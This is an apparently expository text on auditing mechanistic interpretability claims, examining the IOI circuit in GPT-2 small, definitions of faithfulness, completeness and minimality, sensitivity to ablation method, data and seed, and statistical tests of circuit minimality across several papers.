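Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, point out that zero is an arbitrary value that can push the model far from its normal state. Mean and resample ablation remove only the information that varies between sentences and leave the rest, such as the fact that the next word should be a name.

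### The IOI circuit

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) calls the task of completing such sentences indirect object identification, or IOI, and studies it in GPT-2 small, an early language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads. On sentences generated from 15 templates, the model gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56.

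They traced the circuit backwards from the output with a technique they named path patching. For each head, they replaced only its direct contribution to the logits with its contribution on a corrupted sentence, and recorded how the logit difference changed. Three heads clearly pushed towards the right name. They then used the same method to find the heads that influence those three, and the heads that influence those. The result was a circuit of 26 heads in seven classes.

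| Class | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token | 3 | Signal at the second "John" that the name has occurred before |
| Previous token | 2 | Pass information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Induction | 4 | Use that information to send the same signal by another route |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | Copy the remaining name, "Mary", to the output |
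| Negative name mover | 2 | Push against the name that the name movers copy |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Mostly copy names too, but matter mainly when the name movers are missing |

Wang and colleagues give the circuit's size as 1.1% of the model, but this counts every head separately at each token position. Counted as whole heads, the circuit contains 26 of the model's 144, or 18%. The circuit also relies on the model's MLPs, which Wang and colleagues left running in these tests. When they ablated every MLP after the first, the logit difference fell to −1.1, so the model preferred the wrong name. Their claim is therefore about which attention heads matter while the MLPs work normally.

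Interpretability in the Wild ablated heads by replacing their outputs with averages over sentences with three unrelated names. Ordinary IOI sentences always repeat one name, so averages over those would have kept the information that a name was repeated, which is much of what the model needs to solve the task.

### Three formulas

Let M be the full model and C the circuit. F(X) is the average logit difference when the heads in X run normally and all other heads are ablated, and C \ K means the circuit without the heads in K. Wang and colleagues then ask for three things:

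- **Faithfulness:** |F(M) − F(C)| is small.
- **Completeness:** |F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)| is small for every set K of heads in C.
- **Minimality:** for every head v in C, there is a set K of other heads in C for which |F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)| is large.

The minimality formula in the paper's main text has a misprint, and this version comes from the caption to its chart of the scores.

The circuit's average logit difference was 3.10, which is 0.46 below the model's 3.56. This gives the reported 87%, a figure that depends heavily on the ablation method. Wang and colleagues also tested a naive circuit of 13 heads, which leaves out the backup heads, the negative heads and a few others. It differed from the model by only 0.1, so it was more faithful than the larger circuit despite being half the size.

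A faithful circuit can omit components that also do the task. Suppose a model has two heads, A and B, and either can do the whole task. F is 1 if at least one of them runs and 0 if neither does. The circuit {A} is perfectly faithful, but it omits B. The completeness test detects this when K = {A} is removed from both the circuit and the model. The circuit is then empty and scores 0, while the model still has B and scores 1.

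In the circuit {A, B}, either head can do the task alone, so removing just one changes nothing. A researcher who removed one head at a time would conclude that neither matters, as with the two redundant modules in an ordinary machine-learning ablation. Wang and colleagues therefore define minimality using a set K of heads removed beforehand. With K = {B}, removing A as well takes the score from 1 to 0, which shows that A is not superfluous.

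GPT-2 small behaves much like the toy model. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. They suspect that dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network, causes this, but they did not establish the cause. They kept eight of the replacements as backup name movers, choosing the heads outside the other classes whose effect exceeded 2% after the ablation, a threshold they describe as arbitrary.

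Including the backups did not make the circuit complete. The circuit and the model stayed close when K was a random set of heads or an entire class. Wang and colleagues then ran a greedy search that built K one head at a time to widen the gap between the two, and found sets for which it was as high as 3.09, almost as large as the model's logit difference. They acknowledge that the circuit fails this test and that they could not interpret most of these sets.

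### Who chose K?

Searching more sets K makes a researcher more likely to find a failure of completeness, which must hold for every K, but also more likely to find a pass for minimality, which needs only one K per head. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025), a later paper that reuses the definition of minimality, explicitly describes the test as "seeking a subset" with a high score.

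In a circuit of 26 heads, each head has 2^25 possible sets K, or about 34 million. Suppose a head has no effect, and chance variation between samples of sentences gives its score a standard deviation of 0.5% of F(M). For any one K, the score has about a 5% chance of exceeding 1% of F(M) in either direction. If the researcher tries 20 independent sets and reports the best, the chance that at least one score exceeds 1% rises to 61%, much as it would with 20 separate significance tests. Real sets overlap, so the actual chance would be lower.

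An auditor should therefore ask how the researchers chose K, how many sets they tried, and whether the effect appears again on fresh data. Wang and colleagues answer part of this in an appendix that lists the K for each head. For 14 of the 26 heads, K was the rest of the head's own class, which is a natural rule. They chose K differently for the other 12, explaining in the paper only that some heads needed "a more careful choice". For two induction heads, K was the pair of negative name movers. For six of the backup heads, K grew by one head at a time, so their scores depend on the order of removal. Wang and colleagues do not report in the appendix how many sets they tried, or whether they retested the chosen sets on new sentences.

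The paper counts an effect as nontrivial if it is at least 1% of the model's logit difference, but gives no reason for that number. The two weakest heads, both backups, score 0.04, or 1.1%. Because the published values are rounded to two decimals, the true scores could be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.05, so they could fall below the threshold of 0.036. These two heads were also tested with a different K from the other six backups, consisting of "all name movers and negative heads". Removing those heads had already reduced the circuit's logit difference to 0.45, about an eighth of the model's. The two backups may be real parts of the circuit, but the evidence for them is a tiny change in a circuit that was barely working.

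The minimality score is an absolute value, so a head can score high even when removing it improves the circuit's performance. After Wang and colleagues removed two of the three name movers, removing the third raised the logit difference from 1.91 to 2.11, so that head passed with a score of 0.20.

One entry also conflicts with the main result. For the first name mover, K is empty, so F(C \ K) should equal F(C), which is 3.10 in the text. The appendix gives 2.62, which is 74% of the model's logit difference instead of 87%. The two numbers may come from different samples or different versions of the circuit, and an auditor would ask which.

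The simplest protection is to fix a rule for K in advance, such as the rest of the head's class, and report every head's score under that rule. If the researchers need to search for K, they can search on one set of sentences and publish the scores from another. This is easy for the IOI task because the templates can produce unlimited new sentences. But fresh data exposes only chance effects, and after enough removals the model is in a state it never reaches in normal use, where even an irrelevant head might have a real and repeatable effect. To check for this, the auditor can search for a favourable K for heads outside the circuit and see how often they pass too.

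### Circuits that pass and still contain too much

In a LessWrong forum post, Niels and Iván criticised all three definitions with toy examples. In one, node A does a task perfectly, while two other nodes always output −1 and +1 and cancel out. Zero-ablating either of these two makes the total wrong and reduces performance to 0. Every node therefore has a high minimality score, and the circuit of all three nodes is faithful, complete and minimal, as is the circuit that contains only A.

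This example depends on zero ablation. A node that always outputs −1 also has a mean of −1, so mean ablation would change nothing and would show that the node is superfluous. But a similar example supports the same criticism under mean ablation. Suppose one head adds 2 to the logit difference whenever a name is repeated, and another subtracts 2. Neither has any effect in sentences with three different names, so mean ablation over those sentences removes their contributions. Removing either head alone shifts the logit difference by 2, while removing both has no effect. Both heads pass the minimality test as Wang and colleagues ran it, although together they contribute nothing.

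Whether a circuit is minimal also depends on how finely the researcher divides the model. If Niels and Iván merge the −1 and +1 nodes into one, removing the merged node changes nothing, so the full circuit is no longer minimal. One would expect splitting nodes to have this effect instead, since a finer division offers more chances to find a superfluous part.

Niels and Iván object that completeness tests only the effect of removing components, not whether adding one would improve the circuit. A circuit with A and the +1 node counts as incomplete, and removing the +1 node fixes this. The criterion also includes faithfulness as the case where K is empty, so an unfaithful circuit automatically fails both. Finally, a complete circuit has to include every backup head, which they think one can argue for or against. This requirement seems right if the claim is about everything the model could use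 for the task, and wrong if it is about what the model uses when no components are removed.

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) distinguishes four kinds of minimality to deal with parts that cancel each other out. Each is defined for a circuit that already meets a chosen standard of faithfulness.

- A circuit is quasi-minimal if it has at least one component whose removal makes it unfaithful.
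- It is locally minimal if this is true of every component.
- It is subset-minimal if removing any group of components, of whatever size, makes it unfaithful.
- It is cardinally minimal if no faithful circuit anywhere in the model has fewer components.

They illustrate the difference with a network that combines its components' outputs with exclusive or, which gives 1 when an odd number of them are 1. The correct output is the second input, x₂. One circuit's three components output x₂, x₁ and x₁. The two copies of x₁ cancel, so the circuit is correct. Removing any one component makes it incorrect, so it is locally minimal. However, removing both copies of x₁ leaves a correct circuit with one component, so the original circuit is not subset-minimal.

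Stronger guarantees require more computation. A search that removes components one at a time until no more can be removed guarantees only local minimality, and the number of checks it needs grows with the square of the number of components. For the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, that square is about 21,000. Hadad and colleagues tested their methods on vision models, which are much easier to verify formally than language models.

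### The same words in later papers

None of the four definitions matches the IOI paper's. The redundant pair {A, B} meets the IOI definition because each head matters once the other is gone, but it fails even quasi-minimality because removing either head leaves a faithful circuit. Wang and colleagues want a list of everything involved, while Hadad and colleagues want the smallest part that is enough.

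Shi and colleagues define a minimal circuit as one without redundant edges. They test for this by removing one edge at a time and using a statistical comparison to decide whether the effect is large enough. They say that none of their tests requires a search over circuits. Removing edges one at a time prevents a researcher from choosing a favourable K, but the test can then classify both edges of a redundant pair as unnecessary.

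Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, have no minimality criterion. They use circuits of individual MLP neurons and report how many they need for good scores, which was about 200 for making verbs agree with their subjects in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Their faithfulness score is

(F(C) − F(∅)) / (F(M) − F(∅)),

where F(∅) is the result with every node ablated, so a perfect circuit scores 1. For completeness they put the model without the circuit, M \ C, in place of C, and the ideal is 0. They cite the IOI paper for this measure, but it covers only one case of the original criterion, the one in which K is the whole circuit. It would catch a circuit that omits head B in the toy model. It could miss the kind of gap that Wang and colleagues' greedy search found, which appeared when only part of the circuit was gone.

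Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, studied how three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters learn to label sentences from examples in the prompt. They measured the margin, the difference in log-probability between the right label and the wrong one. In the Qwen model, ablating any single head lowered the margin by at most 0.14. They then tested a group of 20 heads that copy labels, using prompts that had played no part in choosing the group. Ablating the group lowered the margin by 0.74, while ablating random groups of the same size barely changed it. Gao and Gao call the IOI paper's minimality criterion weaker than single-head necessity and say they did not apply it. They claim only that the groups matter, which is a weaker claim than that the circuit is minimal.

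They are less strict about faithfulness. On prompts with symbols as labels, their final set of 189 heads raised the margin by 0.89, from 0.55 for the intact model to about 1.44, and they treat this as a success. The gap between circuit and model, |F(M) − F(C)|, is therefore about 1.6 times the model's own margin. The margin rises because some of the heads they left out suppress the answer, so the set performs the task well without reproducing what the model does.

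| | Test for superfluous parts | Verdict on the redundant pair {A, B} |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Each head matters after the removal of some set K | Minimal |
| Shi and colleagues | Each edge matters when removed alone | Not minimal |
| Hadad and colleagues | Four definitions, from quasi-minimal to cardinally minimal | Not minimal under any of them |
| Arora and colleagues | None, only a count of neurons | No verdict |
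| Gao and Gao | Single heads, then groups compared with random groups | Neither head is necessary, but the pair is |

Of these tests, only the one for cardinal minimality looks for a different circuit elsewhere in the model, and even a circuit of the smallest possible size may not be the only one of that size. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) calls a circuit non-unique if a different one is faithful to within the same tolerance. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for a simple copying task from five models, using words of different frequency. The circuits differed in structure, but they found no reliable evidence that the circuits computed anything different. They attribute this to the same redundancy as in the toy case: if several edges can each be spared, a search has to keep some and drop others, and small differences in the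 input can decide which. A paper that reports "the" circuit for a task may therefore have found one of several, even if every part of that circuit passes a minimality test.

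## Does a circuit survive a change of ablation method, data or seed?

Wang and colleagues reported that the IOI circuit reproduces 87% of GPT-2 small's logit difference. To get this figure, they had to decide which parts of the model to switch off, what to replace them with and how to average the results. Most of these decisions are researcher degrees of freedom, like a psychologist's choice of control variables. Searching for a circuit involves more such choices, including which example sentences to use and how to rank components. An auditor can therefore check whether a circuit keeps its score when the test changes, and whether a repeated search finds the same circuit.

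### Six choices behind one score

Miller and colleagues identify six choices that define an ablation test.

| Choice | Options | Wang and colleagues' test |
|---|---|---|
| Granularity | Heads and MLPs; heads divided by type of input; single neurons; sparse features (activation patterns that a second network extracts) | Heads |
| Component type | Nodes, edges, or whole paths from input to output | Nodes |
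| Replacement value | Zero, random noise, a mean, or the value from another sentence | Mean |
| Token positions | All positions, or only those the circuit specifies | Specified positions |
| Direction | Damage a normal run, or repair a corrupted one | Damage |
| Set | The circuit, or everything else | Everything else |

These options allow 384 combinations, though many would make no sense for a given claim. Miller and colleagues surveyed seven earlier studies, and no two made the same six choices.

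The choice between ablating nodes and ablating edges matters because a head's output goes to many later components. Ablating a node replaces that output for all of them, while ablating an edge replaces it for only one. A researcher who ablates only the nodes outside a circuit therefore leaves every connection between the circuit's own heads working, including those the circuit is supposed to exclude.

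A researcher can damage or restore activations, either in the circuit or in everything else, which gives four tests. On a normal sentence, damaging the circuit should destroy the model's performance, and damaging everything else should leave it intact. On a corrupted sentence, restoring the circuit's normal activations should bring back the right answer, and restoring everything else should not. Restoring the circuit is a less strict test than damaging everything else, because restoring it lets information from the normal sentence spread through connections outside the circuit.

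### The IOI circuit under other settings

Miller and colleagues kept the IOI circuit fixed and changed the test. Wang and colleagues had described the circuit as a set of connections at particular positions in the sentence, but tested it by ablating whole heads. When Miller and colleagues ablated connections at those positions instead, the score rose to about 150%, meaning that the isolated circuit's output favored the right name much more strongly than the full model's did. A score near 100% would be most reassuring in this setting, because it best matches the published description of the circuit.

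Ablating at every token position lowered the scores. So did taking replacement values from single sentences instead of a mean, although this difference was statistically significant only for nodes. The circuit did consistently better on sentences in BABA order, where the repeated name comes first ("When John and Mary went to the store, John…"), than on those in ABBA order, where it comes second.

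The score also rises with the number of sentences used to calculate the mean, and about four are enough to reproduce the published 87%. This is probably because an average over a few sentences still contains traces of their names, which push the model towards particular wrong answers. The published figure may therefore understate how well the circuit does on this test.

Even the order of averaging and dividing affects a circuit's score. Suppose the model's logit difference is 4 on one sentence and 1 on another, while the circuit's is 3 and 2. Both average 2.5, so the circuit recovers 100%. If the researcher first calculates a percentage for each sentence, the results are 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Wang and colleagues divided the averages, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores by averaging the percentages.

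Dividing the averages seems safer, because some single sentences gave scores in the tens of thousands of percent. The model must hardly prefer either name on those sentences, so the calculation divides by almost zero. But dividing the averages hides variation between sentences. A circuit that overshoots on some sentences and undershoots on others can still score near 100%, and the scores for the middle half of the sentences alone spanned up to 50 percentage points.

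They found similar sensitivity in other circuits. One helps a model recall which of three sports an athlete plays, and its accuracy fell to zero when they ablated with values from other prompts instead of means. A mean removes information about the athlete, but a value from another prompt inserts information about someone else, which can push the model towards the wrong sport. The drop does not refute the original study, which aimed to locate where the recall happens and did not claim to have found the whole circuit.

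### Inputs on which the circuit fails

An average can also hide a particular kind of input on which a circuit does badly. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for such inputs in three circuits. For each circuit, they paired every one of 1,000 normal inputs with every one of 1,000 corrupted inputs, and measured the KL divergence between the model's predictions and the circuit's for all million pairs. KL divergence compares the probabilities of every possible next token, not just two names, and is zero if the predictions are identical.

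| Circuit | Task | Mean divergence | 99th percentile | Worst pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Name the person who receives something | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Docstring | Name the next parameter in a description of a Python function | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Greater-than | Complete a year so that it is later than the one given | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

Many of the sentences on which the IOI circuit did worst involved a kiss or a necklace. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. Their dataset contained only eight objects, so the circuit may fail on others too. Seven of the ten worst input pairs for the docstring circuit used the same corrupted input, which had a parameter called "file". The circuit tended to predict "file" even though it did not occur in the normal input. The greater-than circuit did better, giving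 the same most likely answer as the model even in its ten worst cases.

This test is harsher than the original IOI test in one respect, because the corrupted sentence could mention a different place and object, whereas the original dataset changed only the names. Some of the divergence may therefore come from information about the object, which nobody had claimed the circuit carries.

A search for bad cases can use far fewer than a million pairs. By their calculation, with 1,049 independent samples, the divergence at the sample's 99.5th percentile is an upper limit on the true 99th percentile with 95% confidence. A sample of any size can still miss rarer and worse failures.

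### Does the search find the same circuit again?

The tests described so far keep the circuit fixed. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, first released in 2025, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) repeated the search for the circuit under different conditions. They used three tasks and three models (GPT-2 small and two billion-parameter versions of Llama). Measuring every edge's effect exactly takes many runs, so they mostly used edge attribution patching (EAP) and its variants, which estimate all the effects at once from the model's gradients.

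For the IOI task in GPT-2 small, they also calculated the exact effects. An edge's importance varied between sentences, with a standard deviation of about half its mean. With EAP, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean. Averaging over many sentences reduces this noise, but a small error can still change whether an edge near the cut-off is included in the circuit.

They measured the similarity of two circuits by the Jaccard index, the number of edges the circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. To imitate the effect of a different sample, they bootstrapped the original examples, drawing 100 new datasets with replacement, and repeated the search on each. The average index was 0.56, which for two circuits of 100 edges each means about 72 edges in common. The index was 0.79 with newly generated examples and 0.80 with paraphrased prompts.

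Entirely new examples changed the circuit less than resampling the old ones did, which is odd. One reason may be that a bootstrap sample repeats some examples and leaves out about 37% of them, so it has less information than a new dataset of the same size. The figure for paraphrases also comes from only two of the three tasks. The bootstrap result is still a reason to be cautious about small datasets, particularly since the Llama models gave less stable circuits than GPT-2 small.

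The search settings mattered more than the data. In one Llama model, Méloux and colleagues ran seven versions of the search for the greater-than task. Six gave circuits that were equally good by one measure, disagreeing with the model on 19% or 20% of inputs. But one of the six had ten edges, only three of which were in the 28-edge reference circuit. For the IOI task, one circuit shared just one of its nine edges with the reference. That result is weaker evidence about the stability of working circuits, because every IOI circuit found in this model disagreed with it on at least 69% of inputs.

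Their index also counts every edge equally, and they acknowledge that a core of edges could stay stable while the others change. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, looked for such a core in six tasks and five models of 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they extracted a circuit made up of the top 10% of components. They then kept the components that appeared in at least half of these circuits. This shared set made up a median of 88.6% of each example's circuit when the components were attention heads and MLPs, but 3.9% when they were single neurons.

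The high figure is less reassuring because much the same components appear whatever the task. On average, removing a different task's circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points less than removing the task's own circuit. For neurons the gap was 29.4 points. Whether a circuit looks stable or specific therefore depends largely on the choice of granularity. Li and Subramani repeated their experiments with mean instead of zero ablation and reached the same conclusions.

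Changing the method of ranking components made a larger difference. Relevance patching replaces the gradient in EAP with a different signal. For the same task, its circuit of heads and MLPs had a Jaccard index of only 0.23 with the circuit from a refined version of EAP. The refined EAP's circuits for two different tasks had an average index of 0.56, so the method affected the result more than the task did.

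The random seed can also change a circuit, since it may determine which examples the researchers draw, what noise they add or where a search starts. Averaging over seeds makes a score steadier but does not show whether each run found the same components, so an auditor needs the circuit from every seed as well as its score.

### One task may involve several mechanisms

A circuit can also change with the data because the model handles different examples differently. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested this by mixing addition with entity binding, a task in which the model reads what several boxes contain and must say what is in one of them. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the addition circuit had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on entity binding. The entity-binding circuit scored 0.12 on addition and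 0.60 on entity binding. A circuit from an equal mixture of the tasks scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding. High faithfulness therefore does not show that a circuit contains a single mechanism.

They then made 32 variants of four standard tasks by changing the wording, complexity or subject matter, and used 600 prompts to find a circuit for each variant. Across three models, they tested 136 pairs of variants to see whether the circuit for each variant also worked on the other.

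| Task | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 43 | 86 | 7 |

In the clearest example, a circuit for retrieving the first item in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on questions about that item and 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Entity binding supplied 101 of the 136 pairs, so the totals mostly reflect that task. Rai and colleagues counted a drop as a failure only if it exceeded the chance variation between samples of test prompts. This threshold does not account for chance variation in the circuit search, so some of the failures might also occur between two searches on the same variant.

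Overlap between circuits poorly predicted whether they transferred, so an auditor who measured only overlap would miss most of the failures. The median Jaccard index was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways and 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way, but 0.45 for pairs that did not transfer at all.

Rai and colleagues propose grouping examples by which edges matter for each one, then searching for a circuit in each group. The grouping largely separated the two variants, without using their labels, for the seven pairs that did not transfer in either direction. For the other pairs, the groups were not consistently more informative than random ones.

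Independent evidence shows that such differences can come from the model itself. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, divided addition problems into 64 types by the number of digits in each operand and ranked the importance of every edge in a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model for each type. The rankings fell into about five families. Problems with a longer first number were in a different family from those with a longer second number, although the order doesn't affect the sum. The model's accuracy also depended on the order, in some cases by more than 20%. A circuit that was stable across all 64 types would have misrepresented a model that does not add consistently.

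### An artefact, or an answer to another question?

One reading of these results is that a circuit is largely an artefact of the researcher's method. If small changes to a test can move a score from 87% to 150%, the score depends on the test as well as the circuit, and researchers using a different test might have included different components in the circuit.

On the other reading, the scores should differ because, as Miller and colleagues put it, "the ablation partly determines the task." Mean ablation tests only whether the circuit selects the right name, while zero ablation also tests whether it detects that a name is needed.

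Miller and colleagues show that whether an edge looks necessary can depend on the ablation method. Their example is a tiny transformer whose algorithm is known exactly because its weights were compiled from a program. It outputs the proportion of preceding characters that are the letter x. One of its edges carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every input. The edge looks unnecessary under resampling, because replacing its value with one from another input changes nothing, but it looks essential under zero ablation, which destroys the position information. Arthur Conmy and colleagues had earlier tested three automatic search methods on this model and a similar one. The methods relied on resampling but were scored against the edges needed under zero ablation, and all three seemed to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues scored them against the edges needed under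 resampling, and made all three work with edges, each method recovered the circuit perfectly.

The second reading fully explains this case, but it doesn't explain every difference. It applies when a researcher can say what question each setting answers. Nobody can name a question that calls for a mean over four sentences instead of a hundred, or for one bootstrap sample instead of another. When results change with settings like these, or when a fast approximation of an effect disagrees with the exact calculation, the cause is estimation error. When a choice does change the question, the paper has to state which question it answers. Otherwise, readers will take a score for choosing between two names as a score for the whole task.

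### Can there be a single right circuit?

Better estimation will not produce a unique circuit if several circuits meet the standard equally well. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) use the statistical term "identifiable" for an explanation that is the only one to satisfy a fixed set of criteria. They tested whether explanations were identifiable in networks small enough to check every candidate. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and had learned exclusive or, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

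Many different parts of this network could each do the task perfectly on their own. For any one of those parts, several accounts of which neuron performed which logical step fitted equally well. The researchers also started with possible algorithms and looked for them in the network. Two different algorithms matched perfectly, each in more than one place. Sampling error cannot explain these results, because the researchers checked every candidate rather than a sample.

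*All Circuits Lead to Rome* reports a similar result in GPT-2. One search found a subgraph that performs the IOI task, and a second search, with a penalty for reusing the first subgraph's edges, found another. The two subgraphs had 1,158 and 1,289 edges but shared only 96, a Jaccard index of 4.1%. With every other edge set to zero, each subgraph gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one on all the test sentences. The paper argues that several mechanisms coexist in normal operation, unlike the IOI circuit's backup heads, which take over mainly after an ablation.

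The evidence for that last step is weaker. When the researchers removed the first subgraph and left everything else running, accuracy fell to 46%, although 1,193 of the second subgraph's 1,289 edges were still in place. Either the 96 shared edges are vital, or the second subgraph works only when much of the model is switched off. The test is also lenient, because it checks only which name is more probable, not whether the subgraph matches the model's logit difference. The researchers even found a three-edge subgraph that does the task. A search over more than 30,000 edges could produce subgraphs that get the right answers in a way the intact model does not.

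Méloux and colleagues leave open whether an explanation has to be unique. If researchers want a circuit only to predict or control what a model does, any circuit that achieves this may be enough. If they want to understand how the model works, incompatible circuits are a problem, and they need stricter or additional criteria. The wording of a claim matters for an audit because a second faithful circuit refutes the claim to have found the only mechanism, but not the claim to have found a set of components sufficient for the task.

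### Running the check

The auditor should start with the published circuit and leave it unchanged. The claim determines some settings. For example, if the paper describes the circuit as edges at certain token positions, Miller and colleagues recommend ablating edges at those positions. The auditor then changes the remaining settings one at a time: the replacement value, the number of sentences used to compute a mean, the wording of the examples, the order of averaging and the measure of success. The report should give every score, the spread across individual inputs and the worst cases.

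The next step is to check where the published setting falls in this range, as with a specification curve. The most flattering score is the one closest to 100%, not the highest, so the published 87% for the IOI circuit looks much better than the 150% from ablating edges. This doesn't show that Wang and colleagues chose their test for its result, particularly since using more sentences to compute the mean would have raised their score.

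Changing one choice at a time can miss combinations that matter. In the IOI tests, for example, switching the ablation from a mean value to another sentence's value had a clear effect for nodes but not for edges. A few joint changes are therefore worth testing, especially when the choices affect the same activations.

Nur'aini, Purwarianti and colleagues (2026) ran a small version of this check in *Beyond Transfer Accuracy*. They found circuits for judging whether Indonesian text is positive or negative, and averaged their results over four seeds. In the smaller of two Llama models, the circuit had about 63 of 512 heads. With the other heads mean-ablated, it kept 81% of the model's accuracy, and ablating the circuit itself cut accuracy by 53%. With zero ablation, the isolated circuit's accuracy varied more, but removing the circuit still did more damage on average than removing any comparison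 set.

Under zero ablation, they treat the damage from removal as the more informative result, because a set of heads can score well in isolation without being important to the model. The reason is sensible, but the measure they prefer is also the one on which the circuit held up. An auditor would ask whether they chose that measure before running the second test.

After testing the fixed circuit, the auditor should repeat the search on bootstrap samples, new examples and different seeds. Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting the average Jaccard index between the resulting circuits and the variation in their error. The auditor should also score each circuit on held-out examples, separately for each variant of the task. If the circuits differ but all score well, the published circuit may be one of several adequate ones. If they score badly on new examples of the same kind, the search probably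 fitted noise in its sample. If a circuit works on new examples of one variant but fails on another, the result may be sound but described too broadly, and naming the variant would correct that.

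## Is a circuit really minimal, and is it specific to its task?

Removing almost any component from a network changes its output a little, so a claim of minimality depends on how large the change must be for the component to count as necessary. Wang and colleagues set the threshold at 1% of the model's logit difference. Shi and colleagues instead compare each edge of a circuit with presumably useless edges from the same model, tested on the same task.

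### Comparing an edge with useless ones

They measure the effect of removing edge e from circuit C as

δ(e, C) = average of |s(C) − s(C without e)|,

where s is the circuit's score on one example, such as its logit difference. The test then has four steps:

1. Add a random path from input to output that gives the circuit at least one new edge.
2. Pick one of the new edges at random, remove it and record the change in score.
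3. Start again from the original circuit with another random path, and repeat until there are 1,000 or more recorded changes. These form the reference distribution.
4. Remove each edge of the original circuit in turn, and count how many of the reference changes its own effect exceeds.

Shi and colleagues call an edge necessary if its effect exceeds more than 90% of the reference distribution. Suppose a circuit has 50 edges and the researchers record 1,000 reference changes. The effect of an edge exactly at the limit would exceed 900 of them on average, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.9 × 0.1), or 9.5. An edge whose effect exceeds only 850 falls 5.3 standard deviations short. Correcting for 50 tests lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.001, which requires a shortfall of about three standard deviations. The edge is therefore judged unnecessary, and one such edge is enough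 for the circuit to fail the test.

Because δ is an average of absolute changes, an edge can count as necessary even if it makes the circuit worse at its task. The same was true of heads in Wang and colleagues' test.

### Results for six circuits

Shi and colleagues applied this test and two others to six published circuits. In the equivalence test, the circuit and the full model should outperform each other about equally often. In the independence test, the model's performance without the circuit should be unrelated to the full model's performance. Two of the circuits belong to transformers compiled from programs, so their correct circuits are known.

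| Circuit | Model | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse a sequence | Compiled | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Proportion of x | Compiled | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction (repeat what followed the same text earlier) | Two-layer transformer | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Four-layer transformer | Fail | Fail | Pass, but see below |
| IOI | GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |
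| Greater-than | GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |

A tick in this table means a pass, as it does in the paper's text. The caption to the paper's table instead defines a tick as a rejected null hypothesis, which would mean that the compiled circuits failed every test.

They then removed edges cumulatively, starting with those that had the smallest effects. They could remove about half of the greater-than circuit's edges and about 20% of the IOI circuit's with little loss of faithfulness. This is stronger evidence against minimality than the failed test, because a redundant pair of edges could also cause that failure. An auditor should still confirm the percentages on new sentences, since ranking the edges and measuring the loss on the same sentences would make the smaller circuit look more faithful than it is.

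The main text says that the docstring circuit passes the minimality test, but the appendix says that only the induction and compiled circuits pass. The appendix also reports that fewer than half of the docstring circuit's edges differ significantly from the reference distribution.

### The burden of proof

This test treats an edge as necessary until the data show otherwise, so a circuit can pass either because it has no superfluous edges or because the test is too weak to detect them. With only ten reference changes and the same correction for 50 edges, an edge that beat just five of the ten would still count as necessary. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often their equivalence and independence tests miss a real failure, and the same question applies to their minimality test.

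The tests used 10,000 reference edges for the two circuits that failed and 1,000 for the other four. In a circuit of 50 edges, an edge fails if it beats fewer than about 87% of 1,000 reference changes, or fewer than about 89% of 10,000. The smaller sample therefore made the test easier to pass, but only for edges between those two thresholds. This difference is unlikely to explain why the greater-than circuit failed, since half its edges can be removed.

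The reference distribution probably matters more. Shi and colleagues report that the reference changes for the docstring circuit are all close to zero, so even a tiny effect exceeds them. The researchers could still remove a few of the circuit's edges without affecting faithfulness. In GPT-2 small, a random path may run through a component that helps with the task but is missing from the circuit, such as another backup head. If more than a tenth of the random paths did so, the 90% limit would exceed the effects of some useful edges, and the circuit would fail the test because it was incomplete.

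The test is good at detecting superfluous edges added at random. Such an edge, if it behaves like the reference edges, has about a 13% chance of beating 87% of them, so a circuit with three of them, independent of one another, would pass only about once in 450 tests. The test is worse at detecting superfluous edges that were chosen because they looked important in the same data. Conmy and colleagues found the induction circuit with an automatic search that uses a threshold to decide which edges matter. Shi and colleagues tested the circuit with the same ablation method and a dataset that Conmy's team had provided. A circuit built by discarding weak edges is likely to pass a test for weak edges, so this pass is weaker evidence of minimality than it seems.

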